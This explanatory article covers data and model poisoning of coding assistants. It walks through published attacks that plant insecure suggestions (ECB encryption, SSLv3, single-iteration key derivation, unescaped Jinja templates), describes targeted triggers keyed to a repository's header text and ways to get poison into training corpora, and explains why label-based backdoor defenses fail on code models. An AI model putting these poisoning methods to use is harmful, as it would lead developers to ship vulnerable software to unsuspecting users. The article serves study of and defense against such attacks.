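# Why insecure-code backdoors in coding assistants evade label-based defenses

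## How coding assistants learn to suggest code, and how poisoning changes it

A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, is a program that writes code alongside a software developer. Some assistants finish the line or function the developer is typing, and newer ones also carry out whole tasks from instructions in plain English. All of them run on a large language model trained on enormous amounts of existing code, much of it published online by people the model's makers don't know.

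An attacker who gets a few files into the training material, or who tampers with a model before others download it, can make the model suggest insecure code in chosen situations and behave normally everywhere else. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. Much of the early work on backdoors concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, and many of the resulting defenses search for inputs pushed towards one wrong category. A coding assistant has no such list, and the insecure code it suggests is ordinary code that runs.

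### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, a bracket or part of a word. (A common tokenizer splits the name `yaml` into `y` and `aml`.) Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token in real files more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | earlier tokens) over all positions in each file. Nobody marks the code as good or bad. The model is trained to predict whatever the file's author typed next, so if many files contain the same careless pattern, it learns to predict that pattern.

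*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained Codex, the model family behind the original Copilot. The team collected 179 GB of Python from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. They then removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. None of these filters concerned security. The team then took a GPT model that had already learned from general text and continued its training on the code. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and several of the best-known attacks target it.

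Training methods have since expanded. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes models that also learn to fill gaps in the middle of a file and follow instructions, and that improve through reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good answers. For one such model, DeepCoder, the reward comes from unit tests, small programs that check whether code returns the expected result. Such a reward favours working code but does not by itself discourage working code that is insecure.

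A trained model outputs probabilities, and sampling turns them into text. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats. Two settings control the draw. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. Top-p sampling then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, often 0.95. Because the draw is random, one prompt can yield many different completions (the code a model suggests to continue what the developer has written). Completions vary enough that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample each, but 70.2% when Chen and colleagues drew a hundred samples per problem and counted any success. A poisoned model is just as variable, and may offer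 insecure code on one draw and safe code on the next.

### A web page with one missing safeguard

Flask is a popular Python framework for building websites. Suppose a developer is writing a Flask function that shows a profile page. The function has already read a username from the visitor's request. What remains is to put that name into an HTML template and send back the page. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, built their explanation of poisoning around this situation, and the two possible endings look roughly like this:

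```python
# A clean model typically suggests:
return render_template("profile.html", username=username)

# The poisoned model suggests:
with open("templates/profile.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(username=username)
```

Both endings use Jinja, Flask's template engine, but their defaults for autoescaping differ. According to Flask's *Templates* documentation, `render_template` turns on autoescaping for files ending in `.html`. Jinja then replaces the characters that have a special meaning in HTML (&, <, > and the two kinds of quotation mark) with codes that a browser displays as plain text. Jinja's *API* reference lists the `Template` class with `autoescape=False`, so a developer who calls it directly gets no escaping unless they turn it on. Willison (2020), in *Turning on Jinja autoescaping when using Template() directly*, shows that one extra argument fixes the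 problem, and admits to often overlooking the default. So a competent programmer might well write the insecure version by accident.

The missing escape exposes the site to cross-site scripting. An attacker enters JavaScript where the site expects a name, the site copies it into the page, and the browser of anyone who opens that page runs the script as if it belonged there. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness (CWEs), lists cross-site scripting as CWE-79. The *CWE-79* entry distinguishes a reflected form, in which the script arrives in the same web request that produces the page, from a stored form, in which the site saves the script and serves it to later visitors. Attackers most often use either form to steal cookies, which may include the token that keeps a victim logged in.

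Both versions of the function return the same page for a visitor named Maria. Their outputs differ only when someone submits text containing special characters, and the difference becomes dangerous when that text is a script. A test that checks whether the page greets Maria will pass for both versions, as will most tests of functional correctness unless they include hostile input.

In this example, the direct call to Jinja is the payload, the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest. Some papers call it the "bait" or the "attack target". The trigger is the feature of a prompt that makes a poisoned model suggest the payload. It can be an odd string inserted on purpose, but an attacker normally can't control what other people type into their editors. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore concluded in *You Autocomplete Me* that the attacker should look for places where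 developers already make security choices. Such a place is a trigger context, an ordinary coding situation that serves as the trigger without any added text. Here it is any Flask function that is about to render a template.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses "backdoor" only for attacks with an explicit added trigger, and "poisoning" for those where the context alone is enough to trigger the attack. The broader sense of "backdoor" covers both.

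### Two ways to plant the behaviour

In data poisoning, the attacker can influence training only by adding files to the training data. In the Flask case, the simplest poison is a set of real Flask files in which the attacker has replaced the safe call with the payload. It may not be hard to get these files into the training data. Schuster and colleagues point out that developers of these models tend to pick popular repositories, that about 600 GitHub stars (similar to "likes") were enough to put a Python project among the top 5,000, and that online services sell stars. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes another route in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. When a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their contents.

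Model poisoning requires more access. The attacker trains or alters the model and then distributes it, for instance inside an editor plugin or as a free download that others build on. Software teams usually record who changed each line of a program, but Schuster and colleagues observe that they rarely keep such a history for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Tampering is therefore harder to notice in weights than in source files. A clean model is one trained without the attacker's poison. It may still write insecure code, because it has learned from people who do.

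The evidence is mixed on whether later rounds of training remove backdoors planted in pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so the poisoned share shrinks, but the backdoors planted in its pretraining experiments did not persist through post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors did persist in agents that work through a command line. Researchers trained three models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, then put them through a clean sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. These models are small by current standards, but a defender can hardly rely on post-training to remove backdoors.

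### Measuring success with attack@k

A model can complete the same prompt differently each time, so researchers measure an attack's success as a rate. The usual measure is attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of k sampled completions contains the payload. It adapts pass@k, which Chen and colleagues used to measure how often at least one of k attempts at a programming problem is correct.

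An invented example shows how it behaves. Four unfinished Flask functions serve as prompts, and the model completes each of them five times:

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | payload | safe | safe |
| B | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| C | payload | safe | safe | payload | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | payload |

The payload appears in the first completion for one of the four prompts, so attack@1 is 25%. It appears within the first three completions for prompts A and C, so attack@3 is 50%. Counting all five completions, it appears for three prompts, so attack@5 is 75%, although only 4 of the 20 completions (20%) contain the payload. With a large k, the metric shows what the model can suggest. The risk to a developer who sees a single suggestion is closer to attack@1.

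The 25% also depends on which completion happened to come first. Chen and colleagues avoid this in pass@k by averaging over every possible choice of k samples. If c of n samples succeed, the score for one problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This formula gives 20% for the table with k = 1.

Aghakhani and colleagues used the simpler method of checking the first k completions. For each type of weakness, they set aside 40 files that the model had not trained on, cut each one off just before the secure call, and drew 50 completions at each of three temperatures. They reported the temperature that gave the highest rate, which somewhat favors the attack. They also ran the prompts through the model before poisoning it. The rate was zero for the Flask payload, but for a different weakness, in which a visitor can request files from outside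 the intended folder, the unpoisoned model produced the insecure call for 12.5% of prompts within ten tries. An attack@k figure means little without that comparison, and studies also differ in what they count as a vulnerable completion.

### How a backdoored image classifier differs

The classic backdoor looks quite different. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a system that sorts American traffic signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They made copies of training images with a small sticker on the sign, such as a yellow square or a picture of a flower, and relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. After training, the system classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a system trained without the poisoned images, so an ordinary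 accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. When the team stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the single-target version of this attack, the model assigns every triggered input to the same wrong class, the target label. With three classes, a defender can test each one as a possible target. Anyone who looked at the poisoned images would also notice that they are mislabeled, because a picture of a stop sign has the label "speed limit".

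The poisoned Flask file contains no such contradiction. The label at each position is the token that comes next in the file, so it is correct even where the attacker's call to Jinja begins. Label-based defenses group the training data by class or test each possible target label. These methods are poorly suited to a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, especially since the payload is a sequence of tokens that also appear in plenty of harmless code. NIST notes that most backdoor defenses were designed for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns.

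### Where a defender can look

That leaves three places to check, and the first is the training data. Whoever trains the model can search the files before training, usually with a static analyzer, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it. Common analyzers such as Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit match code against rules. The documentation for one CodeQL rule, GitHub's *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False*, covers this mistake and shows a safe and an unsafe Flask page. People who only use the assistant can't make this check because they never see the data.

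Defenders can also examine the trained model. A defender who has the weights can inspect or retrain them, but one who rents access to a model on someone else's server can only send prompts and study the replies. Yan and colleagues assume the defender has only this limited access. In either case, a tester can easily miss a backdoor tied to a particular context if they don't try that context.

The last place to catch poisoned code is the output, where a scanner, another language model or a human reviewer examines each completion before it reaches a finished product. This check doesn't require knowing whether the model is poisoned, because an unescaped template is equally dangerous when a clean model suggests it. But it depends on recognising the flaw every time. Aghakhani and colleagues add that an attacker could choose a payload with no flaw, such as code that steers customers to one cloud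 company's libraries.

The first of these checks catches the plain Flask attack. Semgrep's public collection includes a rule for direct calls to `jinja2.Template().render()`, and when Aghakhani and colleagues ran that rule on the simplest kind of poison, it flagged every file.

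## The 2021 attack that taught autocompleters to suggest ECB encryption

The simplest kind of poison, which later papers call SIMPLE, comes from the attack that Schuster and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. Earlier backdoors in code models required the attacker to alter the code the model was reading, for example to make malware pass as harmless. Schuster and colleagues changed what a model suggested in other people's files without altering those files.

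The attack poisoned two models that are now outdated. Pythia, a small recurrent network, once ran in Microsoft's IntelliCode extension for Visual Studio. GPT-2, with over 100 million parameters, was the basis for products such as Deep TabNine. Both mainly ranked likely continuations of the code before the cursor. The results measured on them don't transfer to today's assistants, but later attacks built on the same design.

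### Three small choices

Schuster and colleagues wanted payloads that would create a serious vulnerability and still look plausible where they appeared. They settled on three mistakes that programmers already make. Each one is a single setting inside an ordinary line of Python:

```python
AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)           # safer: AES.MODE_CBC, with a random starting value
ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv3)   # safer: ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv23
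PBKDF2HMAC(..., iterations=1)        # safer: a very large number
```

AES, the standard encryption algorithm, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. Longer data needs a mode of operation, a rule for handling successive blocks. The simplest mode, electronic codebook (ECB), encrypts each block separately with the same key.

Suppose a payroll program uses ECB mode to encrypt two employees' salaries, each in its own 16-byte block, and both blocks read `salary=000050000`. ECB encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't read either salary but can see that they match, so a thief who is one of the two employees learns what the other earns.

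Cipher block chaining (CBC) prevents this by combining each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. C₁ = E(P₁ ⊕ IV) and C₂ = E(P₂ ⊕ C₁), where IV is a random starting value and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The two encrypted salaries almost certainly differ. Both modes decrypt correctly, so a test that encrypts and then decrypts a salary will pass with either one.

NIST (2022) describes the same leak in ECB, but ECB was one of the five confidentiality modes in NIST's standard when Schuster and colleagues did their work. NIST has since decided to limit ECB to uses that its other guidance specifically allows, and an October 2024 NIST draft disallows it for encrypting secret data.

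The second payload, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, selects an old version of SSL, the protocol that protected web connections before TLS replaced it. An attacker who intercepts an SSLv3 connection can steal login details. *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015), an internet standard, prohibited its use. The mistake is easy to miss because developers knew the payload from older code, and it differs by only one character from `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the most common choice at the time. Despite its name, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` was an alias that allowed only TLS, not SSLv2 or SSLv3.

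The third payload weakens password-based encryption. The program turns the password into a key by hashing it repeatedly, and an attacker who guesses passwords must repeat all that hashing for every guess. With one iteration instead of 1,000, each guess takes about a thousandth of the work. Schuster and colleagues cited 1,000 as the recommended minimum, while the current example in *Key derivation functions*, the documentation of the Python library they used, has 1,200,000. In their conference talk, they illustrated the payload with a count of 1. Such low counts have occurred in real software. According to the blog post *Password hashing*, the password manager LastPass had low defaults for years, in some cases a single iteration.

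The attack causes harm only if developers accept the suggestion, which Schuster and colleagues did not test. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) reports a study in which 30 professional developers did three programming tasks, one of which was to encrypt social security numbers. Some used a poisoned assistant, which suggested ECB and a fixed key for the encryption task, and others used no assistant. Across the three tasks, 70% to 100% of developers with a ChatGPT-like assistant produced vulnerable code, compared with 30% to 80% of those with an autocompleter. The groups were small, and these ranges include vulnerabilities other than ECB. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, only 18.5% found the vulnerable line in a piece of AES code.

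### What the poisoned files teach

Schuster and colleagues searched popular repositories for lines where a developer selects an encryption mode, an SSL version or an iteration count, and used these lines as trigger contexts. To make each insecure example, they added one such line to an ordinary file, replacing the developer's original choice with the payload.

On their own, these examples could lead the model to suggest ECB wherever a file mentions the AES module, even when the developer needs something else from it. To prevent this, most versions of the ECB and SSLv3 attacks also included files that use other parts of the relevant module normally. The poisoned files had to be valid Python, but they didn't have to work, because training doesn't execute them.

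An untargeted attack needs nothing more and affects everyone who uses the model, while a targeted attack affects only files from a chosen repository, company or developer. The attacker identifies these files by text that recurs near the top of them and hardly anywhere else, such as a copyright notice, an author's email address or the name of an in-house module. The text has to be near the top because these models take only the code before the cursor as input.

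The targeted attack also needs secure examples. In the poisoned files, lines that select an encryption mode choose ECB when they follow the identifying text and a safe mode such as CBC when that text is absent. Training on these files makes the model more likely to suggest ECB when the identifying text is present and less likely to suggest it otherwise, which hides the attack from developers who aren't targeted.

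Suitable text is often easy to find. In Sugar Tensor, a machine learning library, one line naming the developer appeared in 92% of the files. In 50% of the more than 200 test repositories, over half the files contained at least one of three chosen pieces of text. This rose to 60% of repositories if the attacker could use comments. For each repository, Schuster and colleagues also checked a thousand files from other projects, and almost always fewer than 1% contained any of the chosen text.

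One of their case studies shows how narrow the target can be. basicRAT is a small research program for controlling a computer remotely, and many of its files open with the same unusual arrangement of a standard header, blank lines and an empty comment. That pattern appeared in about 0.1% of other repositories, and about 2% of repositories selected an AES mode. Multiplying the two gives about 2 affected files per 100,000 repositories. A tester who tried encryption prompts from random projects would almost never find one.

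Before poisoning, GPT-2 gave CBC a 91.7% probability at the point where basicRAT selects its mode, and ECB 3.8%. Afterwards it gave ECB 100.0%. In four files from other projects, the average probability of ECB *fell*, from 5.2% to 0.7%. So a tester without basicRAT's files might well have concluded that the poisoned model was the safer one. (The original program wasn't flawless either. A reviewer of the paper noticed that basicRAT and another of the case studies already misused encryption in other ways.)

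### Results when the attacker controls the model

For the larger experiments, Schuster and colleagues took the 3,400 most-starred suitable Python repositories from a 2020 archive of GitHub. They used 2,800 for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. In the model poisoning experiments, they trained each model on clean code, then fine-tuned it on only the poisoned files. Most attacks used 800 insecure examples and up to 1,600 files of the other kinds.

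To test the untargeted attacks, the researchers inserted security choices into 1,500 files that the models had not trained on. For the targeted attacks, they used ten repositories and a set of files from outside them. They recorded how often the payload was the model's top suggestion, how often it was in the top five, and what probability the model gave it, rather than sampling completions as attack@k requires. For ECB and SSLv3, software first removed options that the relevant module doesn't offer and rescaled the remaining probabilities, so "100%" means the model was nearly certain among the few options left.

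This table gives the share of tests in which the payload was the top suggestion after model poisoning. Before the attack, every figure was below 4%.

| Model and payload | Untargeted attack, all files | Targeted attack, target's files | Targeted attack, other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 100.0% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
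| Pythia, ECB | 0.1% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7% | 58.2% | 3.3% |

The attack worked on GPT-2. ECB went from 0% to 100% in the untargeted version and from 0% to 73.6% in the targeted one, with almost no effect on other repositories. The attack mostly failed to make Pythia suggest ECB, and Pythia couldn't learn the third payload because it predicts only names that belong to a module or object, not numbers.

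The top-five figures are less informative. Only a handful of modes exist, so GPT-2 already listed ECB among its five best suggestions in every test before the attack. Poisoning moved ECB higher in the list, which made a hurried developer more likely to accept it.

The targeted results are somewhat weaker because Schuster and colleagues took the identifying text from the same files they later tested, whereas a real attacker would have to work from an older version of the project. However, Schuster and colleagues checked by hand that the payload still appeared when they added a new file to the target, and a copyright notice or central module name is unlikely to disappear between versions.

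### Results when the attacker only adds files

To test data poisoning, Schuster and colleagues mixed the poisoned files into the training corpus and trained new models on everything. For the untargeted attack, a single model received the poison for all the payloads at once. These are again the shares of tests with the payload as the top suggestion:

| Model and payload | Untargeted attack, all files | Targeted attack, target's files | Targeted attack, other files |
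|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 39.5% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

The untargeted attack on GPT-2 lost little strength. But the top-suggestion rate overstates the effect of the third payload. The low iteration count ranked first in 77.4% of tests, but its average probability was 24.5% because the remaining probability was spread over many other numbers. An editor that always shows the most likely completion would suggest it most of the time, while an assistant that samples one completion according to its probability would suggest it about a quarter of the time.

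Targeting weakened more. With GPT-2, ECB became the top suggestion in about half of the tests on the target's files and more than a fifth of the tests on other files, even though Schuster and colleagues had increased the poison to 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure examples. This is probably because GPT-2 made only one pass over the mixed corpus, whereas in model poisoning it made five passes over the poison alone. The leakage helps defenders, because prompts from unrelated projects would expose the attack fairly quickly.

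Pythia's 96.7% for SSLv3 is an apparent exception, and even exceeds the 58.2% from model poisoning. This part of the study divided nine repositories among the three payloads, so each figure for a targeted attack comes from only three repositories, too few to conclude that data poisoning was the stronger method for Pythia.

### Why the accuracy score hardly moves

Schuster and colleagues measured general quality by how often the model's top five suggestions included the name the developer had typed. Clean GPT-2 scored 92.7%. After model poisoning, it scored about 92% in most cases and 91.1% in the worst. After data poisoning, it scored between 92.6% and 92.9%, indistinguishable from the clean model's score. Pythia fell from 88.5% to 86.5% at worst under model poisoning and did not fall under data poisoning.

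The rarity of trigger contexts explains most of this. If poisoning alters the model only in those contexts, accuracy can fall by at most their share of test positions, even if every one goes from right to wrong. If one position in 10,000 selects an encryption mode, the largest possible loss is 0.01 percentage points, far less than the ordinary difference between two training runs. The drops after model poisoning were larger because fine-tuning on a narrow set of files also disturbs the model's other predictions.

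Top-five accuracy also understates the damage. In basicRAT, the developer had chosen CBC. The poisoned model ranked ECB first at 100.0% and CBC third with a probability that rounds to zero, but a top-five test counts this as correct because CBC is among the first five suggestions.

A narrower test can detect more of an attack's effects. Schuster and colleagues also measured how well the poisoned models predicted other names from the encryption and SSL modules. After the targeted ECB data-poisoning attack on GPT-2, the share of correct top suggestions for the encryption module fell from 21% to 0%. That attack left out the files that show normal use of the module. The model-poisoning experiments included them, and the average score for encryption rose from 60% to almost 100%, though the test lines contained only one other name to predict.

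## Why defenses that look for a target label fail on code completion

An attack like the ECB one barely changes a model's accuracy scores, so a defender needs a test designed to find poison. By 2021, researchers had published several such tests, mostly for image classifiers. Three well-known tests look for signs of a target label, the single wrong class that a backdoored classifier assigns to inputs containing the trigger. All three work well on classifiers, but each relies on an assumption about the target label that doesn't hold for code completion.

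### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tested their defense on a poisoned classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. To poison it, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. After training, the model classified any positive review with the signature as negative.

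An ordinary bad review and a poisoned good one now get the same answer for different reasons. The bad review contains words like "dull", while the poisoned one contains praise plus the signature. This difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that units inside the network produce for each input. The defense has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
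3. Group the examples by class, and compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearer of two centers.

K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender must still work out whether either is poison. The most reliable test was to retrain the classifier without one cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. If most of them get their original label, the cluster is probably legitimate. If most get some other label, the cluster is probably poison, and the new label is their true class. Comparing the clusters' sizes takes less computation. In the team's experiments, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15.

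The method separated the poisoned film reviews from the clean ones perfectly. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its most typical words were the signature and "good", "fun" and "funny", which are unusual in reviews labelled negative. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the raw pixels were clustered instead.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because poisoned examples resemble the class they came from, and the classifier has to tell that class apart from the target class. It doesn't need to learn differences within a class. When the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it, the clusters still separated poisoned images from clean ones instead of splitting up the digits. The method therefore relies on the poison being mislabeled examples from another class.

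### Spectral signatures

The method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed also groups the training data by label, but it scores each example instead of clustering. For every example xᵢ with a given label, the defender records R(xᵢ), the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for it, and subtracts the average R̄ for that label. The defender then finds v, the direction in which these centered lists vary most. (In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centered lists as its rows.) The outlier score is the squared projection onto that direction:

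τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

If the defender believes that at most ε examples per label are poisoned, they remove the 1.5ε with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

Suppose four clean examples have the representations (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and one poisoned example has (5, 0). The average of all five is (1, 0). After subtracting it, the squared horizontal distances add up to 20 and the squared vertical distances to 4, so v is horizontal. Each clean example scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 16.

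Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. With as few as 250 poisoned images, the model misclassified more than 90% of triggered test images. Removing the outliers and retraining brought that rate to within 1% of a clean network's.

This method also assumes that a label's examples form a large, correctly labeled group and a small, mislabeled one, and it needs the two groups to be far enough apart. Let ε now stand for the poisoned share of a label's examples, and suppose the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. That is a distance of about 11σ with 5% poison and about 77σ with 0.1%. The method can succeed at shorter distances, and the constant 6 is somewhat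 arbitrary, but the condition for the guarantee gets harder to meet as poison gets rarer.

### Per-label trigger inversion

A defender who downloads a finished model may have no training data to examine. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore reconstructs the trigger from only the model and a set of correctly labelled inputs.

Suppose someone has poisoned a digit classifier so that a small white square in the corner turns any digit into a 4. The defender takes each of the ten labels in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes images of all the other digits come out as that label. Each candidate patch changes an image x into

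x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ holds the patch's colors and the mask m sets where the patch covers the image. Making every digit look like a 7 takes a lot of new pixels. Making every digit come out as a 4 takes no more pixels than the white square, because training has created a shortcut to that label. An outlier test on the ten patch sizes then picks out 4 as the target label, and the patch itself shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

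Defenses that look for a target label work only if the defender can list the possible targets, most labels have no backdoor, and small patches that push every input towards one label are abnormal.

### No label is wrong

A poisoned code file has no wrong labels, because the label at each position is the token that follows. After `AES.MODE_` in such a file, the correct label is `ECB`, and the example has no other true class.

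The retraining test in activation clustering can't reliably identify poisoned files in code completion. If a defender sets aside a group of files that use ECB, retrains the model on the rest, and has it predict the mode in those files, it will probably predict CBC for most of them. With a classifier, that would be evidence of poisoning. But clean GPT-2 never ranked ECB first in any of the untargeted tests that Schuster and colleagues ran, so files whose authors chose ECB in good faith would probably fail too, and the test can at best find unusual choices.

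Grouping the data doesn't help either, because the nearest equivalent of a class is the set of all positions followed by the same token. The group for `ECB` contains the attacker's lines and every legitimate use of ECB in the corpus, and these lines can be identical. Only the surrounding code could distinguish them, and the attacker took that code from ordinary files.

Many of the tokens in a longer payload, such as the direct call to Jinja, are dots, brackets and common names. If 800 of the ten million opening parentheses in a corpus belong to payloads, the poisoned share of that group is 0.008%. The condition for spectral signatures would then require a separation of about 274 standard deviations.

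The groups are also much more varied than a classifier's classes. A digit classifier can treat all 7s alike, but a language model has to assign a probability to every possible next token, so two positions followed by the same token need different internal states if the likely alternatives differ. This harmless variation can hide the poison. In the invented example above, if the clean examples move to (0, 3), (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, −3) and the poisoned one stays at (5, 0), the squared vertical distances add up to 36 and the horizontal ones to 20, so v is vertical. Each clean example then scores 9 and the poisoned one scores 0, so a defender who removed the top scorers would delete clean files and keep the poisoned one.

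Trigger inversion has a different problem, which is that there are too many possible targets to search. The standard GPT-2 tokenizer, which the CodeGen models in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments also use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Running one search per token would be slow but might be feasible. However, a payload is usually a sequence of tokens, and a ten-token payload has 50,257¹⁰ candidates, or about 10⁴⁷. Most are gibberish, but the defender doesn't know which of the rest to try.

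Optimization can avoid trying every candidate, but it has worked badly here. An optimizer can adjust the numbers in an image gradually, but it has to change text one whole token at a time. Yan and colleagues tried three optimization-based methods (GCG, PEZ and DBS) on 20 poisoned code models, and none recovered a payload. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a search of the whole vocabulary as computationally infeasible. Its method instead gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for triggers in those.

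Even a perfect search would find too many candidates, because code normally contains short sequences that strongly predict what comes next. Schuster and colleagues point out that after `import numpy as`, a clean model predicts `np` with almost 100% confidence. Those few tokens would steer nearly any Python prompt towards `np`, much as the white square steers any digit towards 4. If the attack relies on a trigger context, there is also no added trigger to recover.

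### Tests on the poisoned autocompleters

Schuster and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on their own attacks, for the ECB and SSLv3 payloads. Both methods needed some known poisoned files to identify the poisoned cluster or set the threshold. The researchers supplied files from the attacker's own poisoning set, a large advantage that a real defender would rarely have.

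The researchers recorded the poisoned model's last hidden state for each clean or poisoned input. They then either compressed each state to ten numbers and split the states into two clusters, or computed outlier scores. The table shows each method's false-positive rate (the share of clean inputs it wrongly flagged) and the share of poisoned inputs it caught.

| Model and attack | Clustering: clean flagged | Clustering: poison caught | Spectral: clean flagged | Spectral: poison caught |
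|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untargeted ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, untargeted SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, targeted ECB | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, targeted SSLv3 | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, untargeted ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
| Pythia, untargeted SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, targeted ECB | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
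| Pythia, targeted SSLv3 | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

Clustering picked up some signal, since it always flagged a larger share of the poisoned inputs than of the clean ones, but it also flagged many clean inputs. At the rates in the first row, a defender with 100,000 files, 800 of them poisoned, would delete about 80,000 clean files and 688 poisoned ones. Of the roughly 19,000 files left, 112 would be poisoned, so the poisoned share would fall only from 0.8% to 0.6%. Aghakhani and colleagues later mounted successful attacks on a different model with a poisoned share of 0.2%.

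Spectral signatures did worse on GPT-2. In all four rows, the method flagged a larger share of clean inputs than of poisoned ones, so deleting files at random would have worked at least as well. We would expect this if harmless variation dominates the direction v, but Schuster and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

In the best result, the last in the table, spectral signatures caught all the poison but also flagged 17.8% of the clean inputs, a loss that a company with data to spare might accept. However, the same method on the same model caught less than half of the poison for the targeted ECB attack, and a defender can't know in advance which payload to expect. A defender who had the attacker's files could simply search the corpus for the payload's text, as Aghakhani and colleagues note.

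Schuster and colleagues also considered cruder signs of poisoning. If the attacker put all the poison in one repository, only 1.5% of repositories would be as large. But repositories of at least that size supplied about 42% of the lines in the training corpus, so dropping them all would remove too much data. For targeted attacks, the researchers used MOSS, a program that detects copied code, to compare five targets' files with the poison aimed at them. It matched 42 lines on average, fewer than the 46 it matched in randomly chosen files. Fine-pruning, which alters the model instead of filtering its data, weakened most of the attacks but also lowered accuracy.

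### BAIT: searching for a target sequence

Later work tried to adapt inversion to language models. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's desired output instead of the trigger, so the target is a sequence rather than a label. It avoids searching through the 10⁴⁷ candidates by using a side effect of next-token training.

Suppose an attacker has trained a chatbot to reply "Visit our store for the best prices" whenever a secret phrase appears. In the poisoned examples, "our" always follows "Visit", "store" always follows "Visit our", and so on. The model learns to link these words to each other as well as to the secret phrase. If a tester adds "Visit" after a range of unrelated prompts, a clean model will mention a museum after one and a doctor after another. The poisoned model tends to produce the whole advertisement each time, even without the secret phrase.

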